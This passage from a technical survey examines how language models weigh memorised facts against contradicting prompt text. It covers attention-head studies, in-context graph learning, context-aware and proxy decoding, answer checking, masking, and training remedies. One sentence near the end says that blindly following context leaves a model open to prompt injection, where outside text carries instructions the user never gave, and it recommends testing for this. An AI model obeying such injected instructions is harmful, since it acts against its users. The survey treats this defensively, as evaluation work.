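Tuning made all three models much less likely to follow a one-sentence contradiction. In most of these cases, they gave the stored answer instead. Gemma, for example, gave neither answer on 0 prompts before tuning and on only 48 after. With a supporting passage, Llama and Gemma followed the contradiction about as often as before, although Qwen's rate fell by 12 points.

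#### Whether the same heads matter

The team measured overlap as the number of heads on both versions' lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share nine heads, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. The average overlap across the lists of context heads and memory heads was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma. The overlap between two random lists would rarely exceed about 0.05. Only two or three heads per model switched between favouring the prompt and favouring memory.

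Before the analysis, the team set 0.6 as the threshold for high overlap and 0.3 for low. Qwen is therefore a borderline case, and its memory heads, at 0.54, fall below the threshold for high overlap. In all three models, the connections between components overlapped less than the heads did, with values from 0.39 to 0.61. No result was low enough to count as rewiring.

Switching heads off gives stronger evidence. Removing five random heads from the same half of the network changed the context-following rate by at most 3 points on average, far less than removing the selected heads. The same few heads remained important after tuning. Removing them cut the number of prompt answers by 46% before tuning and 38% after it in Llama, 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 95% and 92% in Gemma. The context-following rate fell by fewer points after tuning partly because the tuned models gave fewer prompt answers to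 begin with. In Llama, more than half of the prompt answers remained without these heads, so other parts of the network must also pass on the false statement.

The team also strengthened heads and tried a harsher way of switching them off. All 36 changes in the context-following rate went in the predicted direction. The paper gives the probability of this happening by chance as 2<sup>−36</sup>, but that assumes the tests were independent, and they reused the same heads and prompts. Memory heads had weaker effects. Removing five of them raised the context-following rate by 4 to 25 points, and in Llama the increase was within the range seen when removing random heads.

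#### Whether following the prompt less is an improvement

The team argues that instruction-tuned models can reasonably follow the prompt less often, even though people usually expect the opposite, because the statements are false and nothing in the prompt supports them. A model that relies on what it learned in training therefore gives the correct answer.

That explains the results for single sentences but not for passages, which were just as false yet persuaded the tuned models at least 88% of the time. The models responded to how well the prompt supported a claim, not to whether it was true. The paper acknowledges that such a model may resist a crude one-line attack but also ignore a true update that a user states briefly.

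The direction of the change also depends on the model and the prompt. Kim and colleagues found that tuning made two other models follow false statements far more often, and Fouilhé and colleagues found opposite effects in Qwen3 and Ministral-3. The prompts in *Rewired or Gated?* lack the usual chat format and end in an unfinished sentence instead of a question. Qwen3-14B gave its stored answer far more often with such an ending. The finding that the same heads remain important is therefore more likely to hold for other models than the finding that context-following falls.

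### Listed links and stored neighbours

A model can predict the next node on a graph from links in the prompt or from links it has stored. In 2025, Dai and colleagues used circuit tracing to look for both sources in five-layer models trained from scratch. This method replaces parts of a trained network with an approximation made of simpler units, then follows which units contributed to a prediction.

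In one example, the prompt lists a graph and asks for a path from node 4 to node 7. The correct path is "4 5 7". The trace showed that when the model was about to predict node 5, it had combined the listed links between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 7. Dai and colleagues call this token merging. The models gathered many of the relevant links in the first or second layer in sparser graphs, but relied more on the third layer in denser ones.

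The team also traced how a model recalls a node's neighbours when the prompt lists no links. Some neighbours were already present in the first layers, while others needed contributions from every layer. When the vectors had 192 numbers instead of 96, the model could retrieve all the neighbours from the node's initial vector, before any attention.

These traces show that a small transformer can use both sources, but not which one determines the answer when they conflict. The team traced merging with a list in the prompt and recall without one. To study path reuse, they would need to trace a constrained query whose list breaks the stored path and find where the forbidden node comes from. The stored neighbours may have an advantage if they are available from the first layer, before the model has combined any listed links, but nobody has shown that this causes path reuse.

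### Inferring a graph or copying its links

A deployed model can also learn a new graph from its prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid. They generated word sequences by random walks on the grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B only those sequences. With enough text, the model learned to predict a neighbour of the current word. When they averaged the model's internal vectors for each word and plotted the two directions in which they varied most, the plot resembled the grid. This pattern formed shortly before accuracy rose, so they concluded that the model first infers the structure and then uses it.

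In another test, the prompt placed the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, which conflicted with the calendar order the model had stored. The calendar order remained the strongest pattern in the model's internal vectors, and the scrambled ring appeared only in weaker directions. With enough text, the model still predicted neighbours on the scrambled ring well. The strongest pattern inside a model therefore does not always determine its answer.

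#### The case for copying

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the text, the model can predict "bird" when "apple" appears again. Previous-token heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads use this to find what followed the current word earlier. Every pair of consecutive words in a random walk is a real link, so copying always gives a valid step.

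Arditi measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid neighbours. With all heads on, accuracy was about 0.90. Switching off the top four induction heads reduced it to about 0.60, and switching off 32 reduced it to about 0.40. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads reduced it to about 0.30, while switching off 32 random heads left it near 0.85.

The grid pattern could be a by-product of copying. Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. This single step produced a clear grid without a network or any inference. Copying doesn't fully explain the pattern, though, because the previous-token heads that would do it work from the start of a text, while the grid in the real model appears only after many words.

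*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) tested whether the model uses the pattern. Removing the three directions that contained most of the pattern lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions had no effect. Accuracy was 28% with 32 copying heads turned off, and 20% with the pattern removed as well, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Copying therefore accounts for most of the performance, but the model also seems to use the pattern.

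#### The case for both

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that inference and copying work together. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring made of the same words. When each graph supplied half of the text, both shapes appeared in separate directions of the model's internal vectors. The team argues that copying would have blended them. Repeating Arditi's simulation with both graphs would be a useful check on that argument.

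They also prepared 200 pairs of prompts, one from each graph, that ended in the same word. They ran the ring prompt but replaced the last word's vector at one layer with the vector from the grid prompt. The effect is

E = (Δ<sub>patched</sub> − Δ<sub>ring</sub>) / (Δ<sub>grid</sub> − Δ<sub>ring</sub>)

where Δ is the average score of the word's neighbours on the grid minus the average score of its neighbours on the ring. An effect of 0 means that the model still prefers the ring, and 1 means that it prefers the grid as strongly as after the grid prompt. The effect was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30. In late layers, the swap also favoured grid links that had never occurred in the ring prompt, which the team takes as evidence against mere copying.

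This evidence has two weaknesses. First, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so by layer 30 the vector probably contains a nearly finished prediction, however the model arrived at it. Second, the unseen links were missing only from the ring prompt, and the replacement vector came from the grid prompt. A walk of 1,400 words on a grid with 24 links almost certainly includes every link, so the model could have copied them from the grid prompt.

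In a second, more informative experiment, the team calculated the average difference between vectors from grid and ring prompts and added five times this difference to new ring prompts. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way to the grid, while random differences moved it by about 2% at most. One direction therefore influences predictions across many prompts, as it should if the model represents the graph as a whole. But it had much less effect on individual unseen links.

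Good evidence supports copying as the main mechanism, but whether the model infers a whole graph remains uncertain. A stricter test would leave one grid link out of the walk. If the model still gave that link more probability than a pair of non-neighbouring words, copying alone could not explain the result.

The dispute matters for restrictions because copying can satisfy many of them. If a prompt lists only A→C and C→D, a model can answer "A C D" by repeating whatever followed each node in the list. If the list also contains A→B, copying does not determine whether B or C comes next, and the model has to check which of them leads to D. Constrained queries should therefore include listed links that do not lead to the target.

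### Using these methods to test a restriction

Most evidence about memory and context heads comes from conditions that are easier to study than a typical task. The head experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot run them on commercial models whose weights are private. The comparison of base and tuned models also required single-token answers. This requirement removed all 703 questions about authors and company founders, and 61–70% of the remaining questions were about athletes' sports. A reasoning model's answer could be determined at any point in a long text, so examining only the last token before the final answer may miss that point.

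The experiments also used prompts that contradict a memorised fact rather than prompts that restrict the possible answers. The attention heads that pass on "London" may have no role in detecting that a list leaves out a supplier.

The four-link graph can test this. Suppose the model's stored path from A to D is "A B D". One prompt lists A→B, A→C and C→D, and the other lists A→B, A→C and B→D. The prompts differ in only one name, but the correct second node is C in the first and B in the second. If the tester starts the answer with "A" and each name is a single token, the model chooses between B and C in one token.

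If the model answers both prompts correctly, path patching can show which heads make its answer change with the prompt. If it answers "A B D" to both, the tester can use the logit lens to read the intermediate layers after the first prompt. If C leads in earlier layers but not in later ones, that would suggest that the model used the list but a stored link then overrode it. If C never leads, the model may not have used the list, although the logit lens could also have missed the information. Repeating the test with invented names would show whether the late preference for B depends on the stored link.

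## Making a model follow the conditions

A developer whose model doesn't follow the conditions in a prompt can change the prompt, how software picks each token, the checks on the answer, or the model's weights. The cost rises roughly in that order. Most of these changes make the model rely more on the text in its prompt, which helps only when that text is correct.

### Adding to the prompt

A strict instruction slightly improves scores on passages with altered facts and barely affects them on ordinary passages. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, told six instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to answer only from the passage in the prompt. The average score rose from 60.3 to 62.5 out of 100 on the altered passages and stayed at about 75 on the ordinary ones.

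Repeating the text that the model should follow can also help. Sun and colleagues repeated passages that plausibly contradicted a model's belief. In another version, they added an explanation of why the passage disagreed with that belief. Both changes made the model rely more on the passage, which improved accuracy when it had to answer from the passage alone but did harm when it had to answer from its own knowledge. Repetition did less harm than explanations.

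After repetition, the remaining errors favoured whichever answer appeared more often in the prompt. This is a drawback when the prompt restricts which links the model may use, because repeating the list of permitted links also repeats the names in links that lead nowhere. It is probably safer to repeat the rule than the list.

Asking the model for its own reasons is less reliable. In Sun and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, every model had to write an explanation before choosing an answer, but GPT-5.2 still had its 31-point gap on passage-only questions. *Code over Words* (2026) tested models on Baba Is You, a puzzle game whose rules the player can rewrite. Even with step-by-step reasoning, models acknowledged a changed rule and then acted on the familiar one. Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the conflict was strong. Reasoning helped with Niimi's journal rule, however, so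 a tester should try the task both with and without it.

### Contrasting answers with and without the context

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding. For each token, the software runs the model once with the context and once without it. It then combines the two logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

adjusted score = (1 + a) · logit with context − a · logit without context

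Suppose the stored answer has a logit of 2.0 with the context and 3.0 without it, and the prompt's answer has 1.5 and 0. Ordinary decoding picks the stored answer, because 2.0 is more than 1.5. With a = 0.5, the adjusted scores are

stored answer: 1.5 · 2.0 − 0.5 · 3.0 = 1.5

prompt's answer: 1.5 · 1.5 − 0.5 · 0 = 2.25

and the choice flips. The method amplifies whatever change the context made. Here the context cut the stored answer's lead from 3.0 to 0.5, a change of 2.5, so any a above 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 is enough. If the context had left the lead at 3.0, no value of a would flip the choice.

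Shi and colleagues used a = 1 for passages altered to contradict stored facts. LLaMA-30B, a base model from 2023, gave the altered passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the new method. They also tested prompts that stated an explicit condition. One asked for a quote ending in "early" and began "Better late than", so the familiar ending was wrong. The new method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy on such prompts from 25.8% to 50.6%. The largest instruction-tuned model they tried, FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, gained less, from 82.0% to 88.7%, and its accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

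The method can cause errors even when the prompt agrees with the memorised relation. Suppose the prompt lists A→B, B→D and A→C, so the memorised step from A to B is correct. B has a logit of 3.0 with and without the list, while C rises from 0 to 1.5 because the list mentions it. Both adjusted scores are 3.0 when a = 1, and at any higher value of a the software picks C, which has no listed link to D.

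Lee and colleagues measured this cost on newer models. The scores combine word overlap for free answers with accuracy for multiple choice.

| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed, relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Strict instruction | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
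| Strict instruction and context-aware decoding | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |

On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding turned 12.2% of correct answers into errors. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly answered that a basketball team had won 111 games in a row, and the method changed this to "two". AdaCAD, a variant from 2025, sets the parameter *a* separately for each token based on how much the two sets of probabilities differ. It avoided the loss on ordinary passages but gained less than half as much as context-aware decoding on altered ones.

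#### When the context is false

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested four models on facts that each model had already answered correctly in three wordings. For the test, they added a false passage to the prompt. With ordinary decoding, the models still gave the true answer in 1.0–5.3% of cases. With context-aware decoding, all four did so in less than 1% of cases.

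They write the adjusted probability of a token as proportional to

p<sub>without</sub><sup>1−τ</sup> · p<sub>with</sub><sup>τ</sup>

where τ = 1 + a for context-aware decoding. A τ below 1 moves the answer back towards what the model would say without the context. With τ = 0, Llama 3 8B kept the true answer in 92% of cases where the passage was false, but adopted the right answer in only 2% of cases where the passage corrected a mistake. With τ = 0.75, the figures were 18% and 71%. No fixed setting did well on both.

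The team's own method therefore chooses τ for each token. If the model's most likely token has a higher probability with the context than without it, τ goes above 1. Otherwise, it stays at or below 1. This raised the share of true answers under false passages to between 15.8% and 33.3%. The models were still wrong in at least two-thirds of these cases because the method compares the model's confidence with and without the context, and confidence doesn't reliably indicate truth. The paper's summary omits that the method also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, from 89.5% to 85.8% on passages that corrected a mistake and from 60.4% to 48.4% on an ordinary question set.

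*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) instead uses the model's attention to predict whether the context conflicts with a stored answer. It then sets the strength of the contrast based on that prediction.

Contrastive methods can also damage the form of an answer. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, strong contrast made Llama 3 8B copy long stretches of the passage and made Qwen2.5-7B shorten "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". A tester should read a sample of the new errors before attributing them to the model's choice of source.

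### Steering with small models or attention heads

If the context barely changes a large model's scores, there is little for context-aware decoding to amplify. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, take the signal from two small models instead. They fine-tune one to follow the context and the other to answer from its weights, then add the difference between their scores to the large model's:

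adjusted score = large model + α · (context follower − memory follower)

The large model's weights stay the same. A negative α makes the model rely more on memory. The table shows results on questions that offered both the memorised answer and a contradicting one from the context. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for following the context on harder questions.

| Method | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
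|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 53.1 | 52.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 37.0 | 67.7 |
| Two small models | 66.7 | 89.3 |

Wang and colleagues argue that context-aware decoding fails on large models because their prior beliefs are too strong. That explanation fits the result for Llama but not for Qwen, which is slightly larger yet gained 25 points. The results also show that a plain instruction can beat a more elaborate method, so any comparison should include one.

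Every question in this test rewarded the model for accepting a contradiction, so a high score could mean either that the model follows instructions or that it believes whatever it reads. Strong settings also lowered scores on general knowledge. With α = 2, Qwen's average on part of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 86.5% to 83.1%. In the standard version, the small models must have the same vocabulary as the large one. The software also needs access to the large model's token probabilities.

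Other methods change attention heads while the model is writing. Li and colleagues showed in Gemma-2B that a head can support memory in one prompt and the context in another. To limit this problem, they developed a method that runs the model twice, and they report improvements across 11 datasets and six model architectures without fine-tuning. *COMPASS* (2025) measures how much of each head's attention falls on the supplied text and adjusts heads as the answer develops. Attention to a passage does not prove that a head copies from it, so this measure may miss the heads that matter. Both methods require access to the model's internal activity, so they can't be used with most commercial models.

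### Checking the answer and trying again

Lee and colleagues' method, Accept-or-Repair, changes an answer only if it fails a check. For short answers, the program checks whether the exact words appear in the passage. If they don't, it asks the model the same question without the passage to see what the model answers from memory. The program then uses contrastive methods to generate up to two replacements, and rejects any that repeat the memorised answer when the passage better supports a different one.

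This raised the score on altered passages from 60.3 to 72.8 and on ordinary ones from 74.7 to 77.0, but required processing 1.71 times as many tokens. On ordinary passages, it changed only 4 of 24,639 correct answers to wrong ones. In one altered passage, Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1971. Qwen3-8B answered 1922, the program did not find that year in the passage, and the answer was replaced with 1971.

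The simple word search was also better than the model at finding stored answers. On one set of altered passages, it flagged 99.5% of the answers that repeated the original fact. Three other methods each flagged only 54–55% of them: asking the model to check its own answer, using the answer's probability, and using a separate model that judges whether a text supports a claim.

One version of the method works without access to probabilities, replacing the contrastive step with new attempts under a strict instruction. It scored 67.9 and 75.8, still better on average than any of the eight methods the team compared. This version is probably the most practical for a commercial model.

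The word search accepts any wrong name that occurs in the passage, and it accepts a false answer that comes from a false passage. It can also reject a correct paraphrase. If the restriction is written as a list, the check can be much stricter, because a program can look up every link in a path and confirm the start and end.

Retrying helps less if the model keeps making the same mistake. If each attempt independently has a 70% chance of success, three attempts produce a correct path 97.3% of the time. But if the model succeeds on 70% of the queries and always repeats its stored path on the rest, three attempts still solve only 70%. When every attempt fails, the program can report a failure instead of returning a forbidden path, which may be more useful to the user than a slightly higher success rate.

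### Masking forbidden continuations

Software can also prevent a violation while the model is writing. It translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks what the model has written and which tokens may follow. Before the model chooses each token, the software masks the forbidden ones by setting their probability to zero.

One prompt lists A→B, A→C and C→D and asks for a path from A to D, but the model's stored path is "A B D". If the model gives B a probability of 0.7 after A, C 0.2 and everything else 0.1, the mask removes only the last 0.1, because A→B and A→C are both listed. B's probability then rises to 0.7/0.9, or 78%. If the software picks B, the mask blocks D, because B→D is not listed. The path has used only listed links, but it cannot continue from B.

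To avoid this, the program has to look ahead. It starts at D, follows the listed links backwards, and finds that A and C can reach D but B cannot. It then masks B at the first step, leaving C as the only choice and "A C D" as the only answer.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) applies this principle to structured data such as JSON, which is useless if the length limit cuts it off partway. The software allows a token only if a valid ending would still fit within the limit. Under tight limits, all 90 outputs were valid with this rule, compared with only 3 of 90 without it.

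When the program looks ahead in the path example, it solves the problem itself. If following the links were the whole task, an ordinary route-finding program could replace the model. Masking is more useful when a task mixes formal conditions with judgement, as when a purchasing assistant has to choose a suitable part but can order only from listed firms.

A mask enforces only the conditions written into its rule. The assistant could still name a permitted firm and attribute an excluded firm's part to it, much as the models in Niimi's experiment attributed conference papers to journals. If no permitted answer exists and the mask blocks the model from saying so, the model can be forced to give a false one. The rule should therefore always allow a reply such as "no path", and a program should check that the reply is true.

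### Training the model

Training takes more resources than any other remedy, and the choice of examples determines what the model learns. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the question's own field and the rest from other fields.

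With more relevant documents in training, the models answered better when documents at test time supported the right answer, but worse when documents supported a wrong answer or when there were none. This pattern, which Uzunoglu and colleagues call context addiction, held across model sizes and fields. When a model can find an answer in a document, training does less to make it store that answer in its weights, so it has less stored knowledge to use when the documents are wrong or missing.

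The result for misleading documents has another possible cause. Models trained only with irrelevant documents may have learned to ignore documents, so false ones would not mislead them. This cannot explain the lower accuracy without documents, which is therefore stronger evidence for the proposed explanation.

The size of the effect depends on the task. When small models trained from scratch were given more worked examples in the prompt, they relied more on those examples for simple operations on bits and strings, but not for arithmetic modulo 10. So a developer can't assume that training that worked for one kind of condition will have the same side effects for another.

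#### Learning when to abandon a stored rule

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models to decide when a familiar rule no longer applies. In the text puzzles, a key normally opens a chest but fails at random 20% of the time. In some games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that a given lock has changed is 21% after one failure with the key and 57% after two. Switching tools is the better choice once this probability passes about 44%.

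Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer at about the rates given by these probabilities, 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. After reinforcement learning, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. They now followed the stored rule more often when the evidence against it was weak and less often when that evidence was strong.

This worked only if the models already made the right choice often enough. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that group. When the original training data showed the timely switch in at most 1 in 232 decisions, the models didn't learn it in any of 90 runs and became even less likely to switch.

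A run had an even chance of learning to switch if about 35 groups of attempts were expected to contain at least one successful switch. Developers can estimate this number before training. For example, if a model gives the permitted path in 1 of 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including it, so training would need about 2,200 groups to reach an expected 35 with a success. The threshold comes from models of up to 85 million parameters in one puzzle world, where the evidence was a failed action rather than a written condition, so the calculation is a rough guide at best for a large model.

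When success is too rare, the developer can train for longer or repeat problems. In one comparison, showing 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to all 10. Restarting from the original model made success less likely than continuing the same run.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to combine retrieved text with its stored knowledge and resist misleading passages. The paper does not settle how the model responds as the share of false documents grows, for example from one in five to four in five.

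Training data for written conditions should include restrictions that rule out the stored answer, restrictions that leave it correct, and false statements that the model should reject. Each prompt has to make clear whether the model should rely on the text or on its stored knowledge. Without that variety, a model can score well by always following the text or always ignoring it. Fine-tuning can also correct links that the model has invented, as it partly did on Dai and colleagues' graphs, but a model with a correct map may still break conditions.

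### Choosing a remedy and testing again

If a program can verify the condition, checking or masking is the best place to start, because neither depends on the model setting aside its memorised answer. If the condition requires judgement, the developer can start with a strict instruction and repeat the rule. Decoding methods are suitable when the developer runs the model and the supplied text is reliable and often contradicts what the model has memorised. Training makes sense when the same kind of condition recurs in many requests and simpler remedies have failed.

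The new test should use the same queries and settings as the old one, with and without the remedy. It should also cover cases where following the prompt more closely would be a mistake. Jiang and colleagues use three, which they call correction, resistance and agreement. A tester interested in restrictions can add two more.

| Test | Stored answer | Prompt | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Wrong | States the right answer | The prompt's answer |
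| Resistance | Right | States a wrong answer | The stored answer |
| Agreement | Right | States the same answer | The stored answer |
| Restriction | True but forbidden | Leaves another answer open | The permitted answer |
| Harmless restriction | True and permitted | Rules out something else | The stored answer |

The resistance test shows whether the model has become too likely to repeat false statements from a passage. The prompt should ask for the true answer and warn that the passage may contain errors, so that repeating the false statement is clearly wrong. The passages should be coherent and plausible. Sun and colleagues warn that blindly following the context could also make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions that the user never gave, so the test should include a few documents with such instructions.

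How much lost resistance is acceptable depends on how often the prompt is right. Jiang and colleagues' method cost Qwen2.5-7B 3.75 percentage points in correction tests and gained 14.75 in resistance tests. If ρ is the share of conflicts in which the prompt is right, the method helps overall when

(1 − ρ) · 14.75 > ρ · 3.75

which is true for ρ below about 0.80. The calculation covers only conflicts, so the effect on ordinary questions has to be added separately.

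Since both versions answer the same queries, the tester can count the answers that changed. For example, a remedy might correct the answers to 20 of 100 restricted queries and spoil 5. If the remedy made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. The tester needs to make the same count for the harmless queries.

After any change to the weights, the tester also has to repeat the source-target queries. The model's stored answer may now be a different path that the old conditions don't rule out. The model may also have lost the relation, which would make it seem to follow the conditions better.
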